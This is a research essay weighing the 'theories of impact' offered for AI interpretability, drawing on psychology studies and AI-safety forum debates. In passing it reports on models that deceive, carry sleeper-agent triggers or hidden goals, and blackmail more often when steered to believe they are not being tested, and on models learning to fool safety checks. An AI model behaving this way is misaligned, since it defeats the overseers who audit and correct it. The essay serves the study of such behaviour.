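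According to the same review, people judge an outcome more likely after they imagine several causes of it, and less likely after they imagine several causes of an alternative. A list of theories of impact gives only ways the research could succeed. Readers could write down an equal number of ways it could make no difference, and see how much their estimate of its chance of success changes.

People make a different error when each route is given its own probability. Karmarkar and Kupor ran 13 experiments in which people learned the total chance of an outcome, or the chance of each pathway to it. In one, all participants read that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. Some also read how much each of seven kinds of flea contributed to that total, such as 8% for one and 10% for another. These participants thought infection less likely than those who read only the total.

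Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, replicated this with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Most participants answered close to 58% in both conditions. The effect came largely from a minority who saw the separate figures and answered far lower, several of whom explained that they had averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%. Participants who mentioned the 58% in their explanation showed no effect.

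If we label each of 19 routes with a 5% chance of success, a reader who averages the probabilities will conclude that the agenda has a 5% chance. That is right only if all the routes succeed in exactly the same circumstances.

### Judging a case made of several arguments

In the studies so far, participants estimated probabilities. In research on persuasion, people instead rate how favourably they view a proposal after reading arguments for it, which is closer to what most readers do with a list of reasons. A weak argument helps the proposal a little if readers add the arguments up, but hurts it if they average them.

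Obermaier and Koch tested these possibilities in four experiments in Germany (*The paradox of argument strength*, 2024). Participants read a short text in favour of a local project or a medical check-up, containing one strong argument, several weak ones, or both. They then rated the proposal on a scale from 1 to 5. In the text about a swimming pool, the strong argument was that a new heating system would save energy and reduce pollution, and one weak argument was that scratches would be removed from the tiles.

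| Proposal (people analysed) | Strong argument alone | Strong argument plus clearly weak ones | Strong argument plus moderate ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre (153) | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway line (172) | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool (118) | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Annual health check for young adults (123) | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

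Obermaier and Koch had meant the lesser arguments for the cultural centre to be weak. After the surprising result, they noticed that participants had rated those arguments close to the middle of the scale, which could explain it. Explanations found after the result deserve some suspicion, but the health-check experiment tested this one properly. Before that experiment, 55 students rated 21 arguments, and Obermaier and Koch chose three that were clearly weak and three of moderate strength. As they had predicted, the weak arguments lowered support and the moderate ones raised it.

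The results for the cultural centre and the railway also show whether people were adding or averaging the arguments. Support for the cultural centre was 3.49 with the lesser arguments alone, 3.88 with the strong one alone, and 4.22 with both. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so people must have been adding. Support for the railway was 2.70 with the weak arguments alone, 3.75 with the strong one alone, and 3.47 with both, which is consistent with averaging.

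Arguments that were clearly weak made the overall case less persuasive in all three experiments that included them, but the same two researchers ran all three. They always put the weak arguments first and chose topics that participants had little reason to care about. The few earlier studies of mixing weak and strong arguments had conflicting results.

The effect of adding more arguments seems to depend a great deal on how much the reader cares about the issue. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave undergraduates an editorial in favour of a new campus policy, with three or nine arguments that were all strong or all weak. Students the policy would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whatever their quality. Students it would affect found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

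*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that length alone can persuade because people may learn to treat it as a sign of strength, since strong cases tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones. A busy reader who scrolls through 19 headings and is impressed may be using this rule.

In an older study of mock jurors, more arguments from the prosecution made the defendant seem guiltier, and more from the defence made the defendant seem less guilty. Later work found that extra arguments can have very little effect, even when they are good. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) reports three experiments that Catapano ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala on what people infer about someone who gives many reasons. In the first, 369 people saw an Instagram post that praised a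 brand of iced coffee and gave either three or nine reasons. They thought the person who gave nine reasons was more expert but also more biased, and the two impressions nearly cancelled out. People who saw nine reasons had a slightly better opinion of the coffee but were no more interested in trying it.

The second experiment, with 374 people, compared one favourable restaurant review with ten by the same reviewer and found no difference in persuasion. The third, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten. Reviewers seemed both more expert and more biased with just two reviews than with one. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to leave a single review, and on average they said about three would be too many. Catapano concludes that people become suspicious when someone gives more reasons than is usual in that setting, and expects that threshold to be higher for an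 editorial or a pitch at a meeting.

Most research agendas in Arb Research's review have a theory of change only a sentence or so long, so Nanda's list of 19 is very long by that standard. But Nanda was openly collecting other people's arguments, which gave readers less reason to see the post as over-arguing. They might see the same 19 entries very differently in a funding application.

People who argue about AI risk have noticed averaging too. The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* claims that one very good argument would persuade most people, but 50 passable ones would not impress them. One commenter had often explained why they expected advanced AI soon, starting with the most important reasons. Listeners tended to seize on the first dubious reason and reject the whole set, and the commenter suspected that stopping after two would have worked better.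 Another suggested a simpler cause, that people find it easier to respond to a doubtful point than to say they agree with the rest. These are anecdotes, but they come from conversations much closer to this report's subject than the iced coffee example.

Averaging can be reasonable when the reader is judging the person who made the list, because somebody who includes a bad argument may also have misjudged the others. A commenter on the post wrote that averaging is a poor way to evaluate arguments but a fairly good and easy way to evaluate the process that produced them. Averaging is clearly wrong for evaluating routes to a benefit, because an audit that would work doesn't work less well when a fanciful route is added to the list.

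### When a long list helps and when it hurts

The studies of fault trees and separate estimates suggest that a long list makes an agenda look better than it is, but the experiments with untypical examples, separate pathway figures and weak arguments suggest that it can make the agenda look worse. The likely effect depends mainly on how someone uses the list.

Separate estimates tend to add up to too much, so a person who rates the entries one at a time and then combines the ratings will probably overestimate the total. This applies to a funder with a spreadsheet or a supporter who scores every route out of 10. A person who reads the whole list and forms one impression is more likely to average. For that person, moderately strong entries should make the list more convincing, especially if they are new to them, and clearly weak ones should make it less so. The fourteenth entry on Nanda's list,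 on whether interpretability needs a theory of impact at all, probably makes it somewhat less convincing to such readers.

The effect of length also depends on how much the subject matters to the reader. If Petty and Cacioppo's result carries over, a long list will impress people with no stake in the choice of agenda, while researchers deciding where to spend their careers will look at the quality of the arguments. All this is extrapolation, since none of these experiments used as many as 19 arguments or involved a research programme.

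The same list could mislead its author and its readers in opposite directions. The author has considered each entry separately and feels that the case grows with each one. A sceptical reader averages the entries, so a few weak ones lower their opinion of the whole list. Each may then suspect the other of bias, although they disagree mainly about how to combine the entries.

### Producing reasons for a favourite

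Lagnado and Sloman note that people tend to find reasons for views they already hold and to neglect reasons against them. One of the studies they cite, by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), also found a way to reduce the effect of this bias. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were. Writing down a reason against their answer made their confidence more realistic, but writing down a reason for it did not, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons.

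Experiments on hiring show how a preference can shape the reasons people give without making any of them false. In 2004 Norton, Vandello and Darley asked male students to choose between two finalists for a manager's job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When nothing indicated the finalists' sex, 76% chose the one with more education. That share was 75% when the better-educated finalist was a man and the other a woman, and 43% when the sexes were reversed. The students explained their choices by the finalists' qualifications. About half called education the most important consideration when the man had more of it, compared with about a fifth when the woman did.

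Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found the same thing with a man and a woman who were candidates for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever the man offered, though they didn't misjudge the candidates' strengths. They favoured the woman in the same way for a professorship in women's studies. When participants in a further experiment had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

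The evidence that people shift their criteria is weaker than its fame suggests. These two papers support each other, but both come from a time before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney and colleagues, 2020), a later replication project in which Uhlmann took part, did not find the original preference for the man as police chief. That result counts against a stable bias towards men. We learn less from it about how people behave when they have a favourite, because participants with no preference for the man have no reason to adjust the criteria to suit him.

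If researchers behave like these participants, we should expect a supporter's view of what AI safety needs to shift towards what interpretability provides, rather than expect their list to contain false statements about interpretability. While the field hopes to understand whole models, supporters will think complete understanding is essential. When that turns out to be hard, they will think partial understanding was what mattered all along. The same change could also be an honest response to evidence. As a precaution, Uhlmann and Cohen's last experiment suggests writing down what an agenda must achieve, and how much each achievement is worth, before comparing the agendas.

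Reading weak arguments for a view can also encourage people who hold it to produce more arguments. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) describes studies by Akhtar, Paunesku and Tormala. In the first, 165 Americans read either weak or strong arguments for re-electing Barack Obama. Among his supporters, those who read the weak arguments were more willing to try to persuade others, because they felt more confident that they had something to add. In a later study, people who were unsure of their opposition to an all-vegetarian school cafeteria wrote longer messages against it after reading weak arguments on their own side. A list with some weak entries may similarly prompt sympathetic readers to suggest better ones, which would help to explain why lists of theories of impact have multiplied.

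### When a funder asks for the story

The participants in the hiring experiments may not have noticed what they were doing, but academics who apply for grants often do. For some years, British and Australian funders asked applicants to explain what effect their research would have outside the university, which amounts to asking for a theory of impact. Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed about 50 academics at one research-intensive university in each country. Many described the statements as exaggerated or invented. They said that nobody could know the effects of research before doing it, but that an honest answer would have put their funding at risk. Some called the statements lies, and one professor doubted that any academic had never embellished an application. British funders stopped requiring a separate impact statement in 2020.

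The interviews covered only two universities, so they don't show how common this is, and people who agree to talk about impact statements may have stronger feelings about them than their colleagues. Nobody can replicate the study as they would an experiment. But it is the only research here about scientists describing the value of their own work, and it shows that asking researchers for theories of impact can lead them to produce some whether or not they believe them. Applicants in AI safety face a similar temptation, since funders and colleagues regularly ask how a project will reduce risk. Nanda's list is a poor example of this because no grant depended on the post.

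None of these studies tested alignment researchers, and it appears no other published experiment has. The test of garage mechanics came closest to testing experts, and their expertise reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Alignment researchers might do better because many of them know this literature well, or worse because they care more about the answer than the mechanics did.

Even a proven bias would not make the reasons false. In the construction-company experiment, education was a qualification for the job, and the students who chose the better-educated man for the wrong motive still chose someone who had it.

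## How researchers argue about work with many possible uses

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie answered every entry on Nanda's list in a 2023 critique, but began with three objections to the list as a whole. Segerie argued that another method would probably serve each goal better, that one agenda should not pursue so many goals at once, and that the work could do harm.

Segerie's most common complaint about individual entries on Nanda's list is that interpretability is not the most direct way to the goal. Segerie argues that people who want rival developers to cooperate should work on governance, and that people who want companies to check their models before release should test how the models behave. In the fourteenth entry, Nanda asks in what world it would not help to understand black-box systems, and Segerie answers that it would be one with limited money and people.

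Lewis's argument about suspicious convergence supports Segerie here, since the best tool for one goal is seldom the best for another. But an agenda can be second-best for every goal and still be worth pursuing, just as a phone is worth having even though a camera takes better photographs. A second-best method is also useful if it works in cases where the best one fails. A Google DeepMind team makes this argument in a 2025 post on how interpretability researchers can contribute to safety. The team does not expect interpretability to make AI safe by itself, but thinks it has different weaknesses from other methods and can cover some of theirs.

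Segerie worries about false reassurance, but also that understanding how a model works can help people build more capable ones. For example, researchers used the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism by which language models continue a repeated pattern, to design better models. Companies can also point to safety research to make the rest of their work look responsible. Segerie concludes that a list of benefits is incomplete until its author explains why the benefits outweigh the harms.

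Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, replied under the post that several of these worries apply to every technique for building aligned models. Any such technique can also help people who only want more capable models, and training against any safety check partly trains the model to fool it. Shah suggested retitling the post something like "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie's own strategy was to slow AI development through a culture of safety, perhaps for decades. To someone who thinks that is achievable, most technical agendas are less valuable, not just interpretability. So the objection that interpretability could do harm may be a reason to do less technical work, but it is little help in choosing between interpretability and its technical rivals.

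### One tool for two goals

Segerie argues against serving many goals at once by borrowing from an essay on charity, which advises donors to buy warm feelings and effective help separately. A donor who looks for one charity that provides both will usually get less of each. Research tools differ in that people can develop a tool once and then use it for several purposes.

Shah's reply gives a good example: a tool that would identify the facts on which a model's decision depends. Testers could use it to construct situations in which one of those facts changes but the right decision stays the same, and see whether the model goes wrong. After an alarming incident, investigators could use it to find out whether the model was deceiving its users or had missed a relevant fact.

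Suppose that ten researchers can either build this tool or split into two groups of five, each pursuing one of the goals by the most direct method. The tool has a 30% chance of working, and if it works, it has an 80% chance of serving each goal. Each group of five has a 20% chance of success. I made up these figures, and I treat the chances as independent, except that the tool can't serve either goal unless it works.

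| Plan | Chance of reaching each goal | Expected number of goals reached | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for both goals | 24% | 0.48 | 29% |
| Two separate projects | 20% | 0.40 | 36% |
| One tool, weakened by compromise | 18% | 0.36 | 25% |

The shared tool is the better plan if achieving both goals is worth as much as the two benefits added together. Testing a model and explaining an incident are fairly separate jobs, so the tool is probably better here. Separate projects are better if one success would provide nearly all the value, because one can succeed when the other fails. That would probably be the case if the goals were two ways of catching the same deceptive model.

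Segerie's principle best describes the case in the last row. Testers want something fast enough to run on thousands of situations, while investigators want a reliable account of a single one. If designing for both lowers the tool's chance of serving each goal from 80% to 60%, separate projects do better on either measure. Segerie's objection is sound when the goals require conflicting design choices or when one success is enough, but it is not a general rule. Segerie has since said that the objection matters less than it did in 2023.

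### Uses that nobody can foresee

Richard Ngo, who had warned in 2019 about fields that keep their conclusions after changing their reasons for them, disagreed strongly with Segerie's post. He thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone was enough to recommend it.

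Ngo also thought that alignment researchers do too much backchaining, which means choosing today's work by reasoning backwards from a desired end state. In Ngo's view, they should more often look for investigations that give useful feedback now and follow where those lead. But Ngo accepted that too many newcomers were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie had reported that 14 of the 16 final projects on one training course in 2023 were about it.

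If Ngo is right, the case for interpretability would be the same without Nanda's list, but Ngo's argument doesn't support any of the individual routes on it. The argument is also nearly impossible to refute, because nobody can test a use that nobody has thought of. Someone whose other reasons had failed could therefore fall back on it. The dates are evidence against that here, because Nanda's fourteenth entry made much the same appeal to understanding a year before Segerie's critique.

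In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists fields that people once dismissed as obscure but that later proved important. Number theory became the basis of modern encryption, and information theory became the basis of digital communication. Theoretical physics led to the atomic bomb, and neural networks, once mocked as a dead end, now dominate AI. Potts's list succeeds in its aim of encouraging discouraged researchers, but it includes only fields that turned out to matter. To estimate the odds for interpretability, we would also need to know how many obscure fields stayed obscure. The atomic bomb also shows that an unforeseen use can be harmful.

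Unforeseen uses may also arrive too late to reduce the risk, after the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction half a century before the first public power stations opened. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, arrives within two to five.

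David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, developed the Galileo example most fully, at a December 2025 workshop and later in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). Bau described how the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles in 1600, a practical trade. Galileo ground his own lenses from their glass and improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators could now see ships long before the naked eye could, and they doubled Galileo's salary. He then turned the telescope from ships to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

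A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had spent years on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports the narrower claim that curiosity is useful when someone has a definite question and an instrument that already works. Bau also has a different benefit in mind from most entries on Nanda's list. For Bau, learning what it means to think is worthwhile even if it has no practical use. Someone who agrees can value interpretability regardless of its effect on safety, but cannot use that value as evidence that interpretability reduces risk.

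### A bet on new capacities

Shah gave a more modest defence in the same discussion of Segerie's post. Shah sees interpretability mainly as a bet on "new affordances", capacities researchers can use to build new alignment techniques or improve existing ones. For instance, a method that checks which topics a model is thinking about could let two AI debaters criticise each other's private reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah added that it is unclear how much this would improve on ordinary cross-examination.

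Shah does not plan current work strictly backward from such examples, because nobody can predict what several more years of research will make possible. But the view still affects which projects look worthwhile. By 2023 Shah was less interested in working out by hand how a model performs a simple task, because those projects kept applying the same well-tested techniques. Shah preferred to try interpretability on practical problems, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail.

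In terms of the earlier arithmetic, this is a bet on the shared bottleneck, because research that makes a trustworthy tool more likely improves every route that needs the tool, including routes nobody has listed. This bet is also easier to show wrong than Ngo's, since people can check after a few years whether any new capacities have appeared.

Nanda later reviewed the list and largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. Nanda was undecided about how much theories of impact should guide daily work, compared with simply doing good science and taking easy opportunities, but still preferred to keep several in mind. But if no result could ever lead researchers to drop a project, keeping several theories in mind only reassures them.

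### Google DeepMind's rules

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published rules that specify how to use the routes to impact. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and now distinguishes focused projects from exploratory ones.

A focused project starts from one theory of impact. The researchers pick a problem that has to be solved for the work to have that impact, then a proxy task on which they can measure progress today. In one project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted better control over what a model learns from its training data. Sometimes every example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. Their proxy task was to train a model on data like this and stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found that blocking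 the unwanted concepts inside the model during training worked. The theory of impact stayed the same throughout, so a failed method gave them no excuse to change the goal.

Exploratory projects start from curiosity, and the team allows them to have several theories of impact at once. It advises researchers to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks good from several perspectives and often resembles future AI systems in some important way. One example is studying models that reason at length before they answer. In the companion post, the team expects progress on these models to help explain harmful actions, investigate behaviour that a monitor has flagged, and clarify whether models have anything like goals. An exploratory project still needs at least one somewhat plausible story of how it would help.

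The researchers also set a time limit in advance. Google DeepMind's team aims for two weeks, and advises people to extend a project at most once if they have not found a proxy task by then. At the end they must show on some objective task that they learned something real, and claims made only in interpretability terms are not enough. Finding a component that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence. It is better to show that changing the model's activity in a certain way makes it blackmail people more often.

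The case for a robustly useful setting also rests on a list of perspectives, any one of which would be enough to make it useful. The list is short, but it has the same weakness as a long one if all the perspectives share an assumption. One of the team's readers identified one such assumption, that current models behave enough like future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. The reader expected this to stop working once models are clever enough to notice the trick. It might therefore be more informative to train a model to watch for the trick and see which methods still work, even though the team does not count such artificial models as robustly useful settings.

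The team replied that constructed models are good for testing one specific prediction, but that people who explore them freely may only discover quirks of how the models were built. The reader largely accepted this point about exploration but still preferred constructed models for developing methods. So a setting can look useful from several perspectives and still be the wrong place to test whether a tool will work on a more capable model.

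### Many uses and no clear goal

The Google DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted a check at the end. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team thinks that splitting activity this way could serve many theories of impact, and that the tool therefore partly qualifies as a robustly useful setting. It spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders.

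Researchers usually measured how accurately the parts, added back together, reproduced the original activity when only a certain number of them were active. They found designs that improved this score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use, and the team now sees no clear goal that reducing it would have served. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it looked at what the tool could do on specific tasks. Some results were good, but others were poor enough that the team cut back the work.

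This supports the soundest part of Segerie's objection to serving many goals. Researchers have a reason to stop working on a tool if it fails at its only purpose, but if it has a dozen purposes, they can respond to a failure at one by pointing to the others, and go on improving a metric that is irrelevant to all twelve.

### Choosing the test afterwards

The team lets people on exploratory projects choose the proxy task after they have their result. This seems to encourage motivated search, since a researcher attached to an idea can look for a task that it happens to pass.

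Suppose a mistaken idea passes any given test 5% of the time and a correct one passes 50% of the time. If the researcher names a single test in advance, a pass multiplies the odds that the idea is correct by 10. If the researcher can run up to ten independent tests and report only that one succeeded, a mistaken idea passes at least one 40% of the time and a correct idea almost always does, so the report multiplies the odds by only 2.5. If readers then learn that the other nine tests all failed, the full results divide the original odds by about 32. Choosing a test after seeing the results therefore does little damage if the researcher reports every test.

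Another safeguard is to test an idea in a way that played no part in selecting it, as one of the Google DeepMind team's own examples shows. Researchers studying why models invent facts found parts of a sparse autoencoder that seemed to track whether a model knew about a person or thing. They then showed that activating these parts could make the model invent facts about things it did not know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team concedes that there are many ways to find some intervention with this effect, but it found the result convincing because the researchers had identified these parts without looking at whether the model declined to answer.

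Naming the test in advance can also distort a result. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic pushed a model towards believing it was in real use rather than being tested, to see what would happen. The model blackmailed people more often. If the researchers had set out to increase blackmail, they could have found a change that simply made the model behave worse, and they would have learned nothing about what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

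The more serious gap is that a test chosen afterwards can show whether a finding is true but not whether it is useful, two questions that Nanda separates. In another project that the team supervised, researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason. The two differed mostly at a few points, such as the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to check its work. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. When they used the reasoning model to trigger backtracking in the ordinary one, they recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance.

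That is good evidence that the guess was right. It has no direct connection to safety, and Google DeepMind's team says it needs none, because the project was already in an important setting. The case for usefulness therefore depends entirely on the choice of setting, and the team admits that its idea of a robustly useful setting is fuzzy and subjective. Motivated search is more likely to affect this choice than the choice of test. Someone who loves a topic can probably think of several perspectives from which it looks useful, just as supporters of interpretability thought of 19.

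The team excludes some popular topics, including toy models and very small language models, unless a project has an especially convincing goal and proxy task. This counts in the team's favour, because many interpretability researchers enjoy working on such models, and a standard invented to justify existing work would have allowed them.

### The dispute over the rules

Ngo was the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin against Google DeepMind's rules. Ngo expected that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs would itself steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Ngo argued that a Newton who considered only plans likely to work within ten years would have felt rushed and might never have found his theory. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the alignment problem and was settling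 for small improvements or for evidence to show politicians. Ngo later clarified that this wider complaint was not mainly about Nanda's team.

Shah answered that many people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Another commenter, apparently Nanda, agreed and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment. Larger advances might reduce the risk further, or people might work on them for years and get nothing.

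Pressed by Shah, Ngo withdrew the word "marginalist" and separated three kinds of work: efforts whose effects are mainly political, engineering that makes models better aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wanted more science, and feared that the new approach would be presented as engineering but turn out to be mainly political. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently in tests could help developers correct them, or it could mostly supply evidence to persuade company leaders. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

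Nanda's team and Ngo also meant different things by robustness. Nanda's team calls a setting robustly useful if several theories of impact favour it. Ngo calls work robustly good if we can be confident that it does more good than harm. Ngo thinks only principled attempts at understanding meet this standard, and that in AI safety these include little beyond interpretability and the mathematical study of agents. Ngo can't tell whether most other work helps or hurts. Shah replied that almost any group's work, including scientific work, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, and that engineering still reduces risk substantially on average. A long list of uses can't settle this disagreement, because it contains only benefits and Ngo's doubt is about harms.

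Another commenter objected to the appeal to curiosity, arguing that curiosity was perhaps the main force behind AI progress until recently and so helped create the danger that safety researchers now face. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aim aside when it began to pursue measurable performance. Ngo acknowledged that such an explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

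In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal that Nanda's team had abandoned. He argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, whereas someone who fixes broken software by changing settings at random gets no such warning. Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but thinks that work on understanding models can provide it. Researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. The tests measure understanding directly and safety only indirectly, so they will satisfy people who share Ngo's view that understanding is reason enough.

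*The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that the team's tests may select the wrong work. If projects must beat simpler methods on a task, the ones that do will survive whether or not they produce any understanding. Nanda's team would accept that its tests favor the methods that perform best, since it tells researchers to try the simplest methods first and use whatever works. Whether this is a fault depends on whether today's tasks resemble the ones that will matter.

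The team agrees with Ngo that curiosity has sometimes led to discoveries that planning would have missed, and it wants part of the field to keep working that way. But its main reply is that such work will probably attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so it advises the next researcher to choose a practical goal. One of Gao's critics also favored a mix. This critic thought that complete understanding of a model was probably impossible, but wanted some ambitious projects in the overall portfolio because they seem especially likely to produce new capacities. Both views depend on how many people already do each kind of work, and Nanda's team admits it is hard to tell whether the ambitious kind is overcrowded.

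## What became of the routes claimed for interpretability

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the ambitious kind of interpretability alone occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Whether that is too many depends partly on what interpretability has achieved. Nanda recorded what people hoped for from it in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* in 2022, which makes a rough check possible. After more than four years, there should be some sign of which routes are starting to work, though Nanda did not offer them as dated forecasts, and a route that has not worked by December 2026 may still work later.

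### What people expected in 2022 and 2023

The ranking by Nanda's small discussion group is the nearest thing to a forecast. Its members ranked speeding up other alignment research first, followed by auditing for deception, auditing a finished model, and looking for real examples of the ways AI might go wrong. Microscope AI, regulation and cooperation between rival developers came last, in that order. Nanda called the ratings "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and didn't expect the participants to stand by them.

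The group also disagreed about when interpretability tools would be most useful, a question that events could in principle settle. Nanda was keener than the others on auditing finished models and more doubtful about using the tools in training. Nanda argued that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so a model that deceives perfectly in its answers might still be easy to catch by examining its internals. Others were more doubtful about audits. They thought a model that expects someone to inspect its thoughts might learn to deceive out of habit, leaving no deceptive thought to find, but that a tool used during training could steer the process away from deceptive models before any of them became skilled enough to fool it.

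Jenny Nitishinskaya's 2023 workshop exercise produced preferences but no scores. Three people who gave feedback beforehand each named a different favourite: scientific understanding, editing models, and auditing. The workshop attendees were most excited about five uses: auditing, general scientific understanding, unlearning (removing knowledge or an ability from a model), getting a model to reveal what it knows, and mechanistic anomaly detection (flagging an answer when the model has reached it in an unusual way). Nitishinskaya had expected more scepticism about the last two. The attendees had chosen to come to a session on this subject, so they were not a representative sample of the field.

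Enough evidence exists to score eight of Nanda's 19 routes. A "simpler method" in the table's last column is one that doesn't look inside the model.

| Route (rank in 2022) | What would count as success | What had happened by December 2026 | Did a simpler method do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up alignment research (1st) | Researchers find out why a model or a test went wrong, and fix it | Several clear cases | Sometimes |
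| Auditing for deception (2nd) | Tools reveal something that a model conceals | Some real finds, but the tools miss most planted motives | Outside tests found the first major examples |
| Auditing a finished model (3rd) | Developers can rely on a clean result | Tools contribute to audits, but a clean result proves little | Neither kind of method can clear a model |
| Predicting future systems (7th) | Knowledge of mechanisms forecasts what later models will do | No reliable forecasts | Yes, trends in measured performance |
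| AI that interprets other AI (9th) | A trusted model explains a more capable one | Models put the activity of their own copies into words | No |
| Use in training (13th) | Training with the tools produces honest models, not models that fool the tools | A modest version works in experiments | Probably, with better training data |
| Microscope AI (17th) | People learn what a model knows without letting it act | One good example, in chess | Probably, by asking a general-purpose model |
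| Regulation (18th) | Rules make use of what the tools find | No clear case | Yes, outside tests and benchmarks |

The two routes the group ranked highest have done fairly well, and regulation, which it ranked near the bottom, has not. But auditing finished models and predicting future systems have achieved less than using AI to interpret other AI, which the group ranked below both.

### A critic's grades

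Around the turn of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie revisited the 2023 critique and estimated how likely each of its claims was to be correct. The claims are criticisms, so a high estimate counts against interpretability.

| Claim in the 2023 critique | Segerie's later confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Over 90% |
| Reverse-engineering of models is not getting far | Over 90% |
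| Microscope AI is of little use | 70–90% |
| Interpretability can give a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Most goals are easier to reach without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability would help people build more capable AI | 10–30% |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% |

The fifth claim was central to the critique, and Segerie still thought it basically right for the time being. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer models, and Segerie could not name one of its techniques that beat older methods at a practical goal outside toy problems. Segerie also noted that the first major audits for deception had come from outside interpretability. Apollo Research, for example, had demonstrated deception using only carefully written prompts. Segerie proposed replacing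 "out of reach" with the milder claim that auditing for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability.

As the critique's author, Segerie had an interest in grading it well, and remained "very happy" to have written it. But Segerie's view of the agenda had become more favourable overall, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that steer a model by changing its internal activity. Segerie was surprised to see sparse autoencoders work on large models, because friends had tried the idea behind them earlier without success.

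### The tests of sparse autoencoders

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind was losing confidence in the same tool after trying it on specific tasks. One test used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect properties such as whether a request is harmful. The team predicted that a probe built from a few readable parts would handle unfamiliar material better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on unlearning were similarly poor.

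Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. They helped explain why models invent facts, helped researchers extract a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model, and revealed that a model plans ahead. The team concluded that the tool is good for discovery, but that anyone with a definite target will do better by collecting and studying examples of it. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in June of that year.

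There was at least one practical success. According to Segerie's review, a project called Sieve claimed to have steered a model with a sparse autoencoder where written instructions failed because the prompts were so long that the model ignored them. The method had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. Segerie thought the result might still be a toy example.

A tool for discovery can't show that something is absent. Segerie pointed out that a sparse autoencoder might recover only 65% of the variation in a model's activity. Segerie also gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until it meets a secret trigger. If researchers train the autoencoder on ordinary text that never contains the trigger, Segerie expects no part of it to represent the hidden behaviour. A list of everything the autoencoder found would then look reassuring but couldn't guarantee that the behaviour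 is absent.

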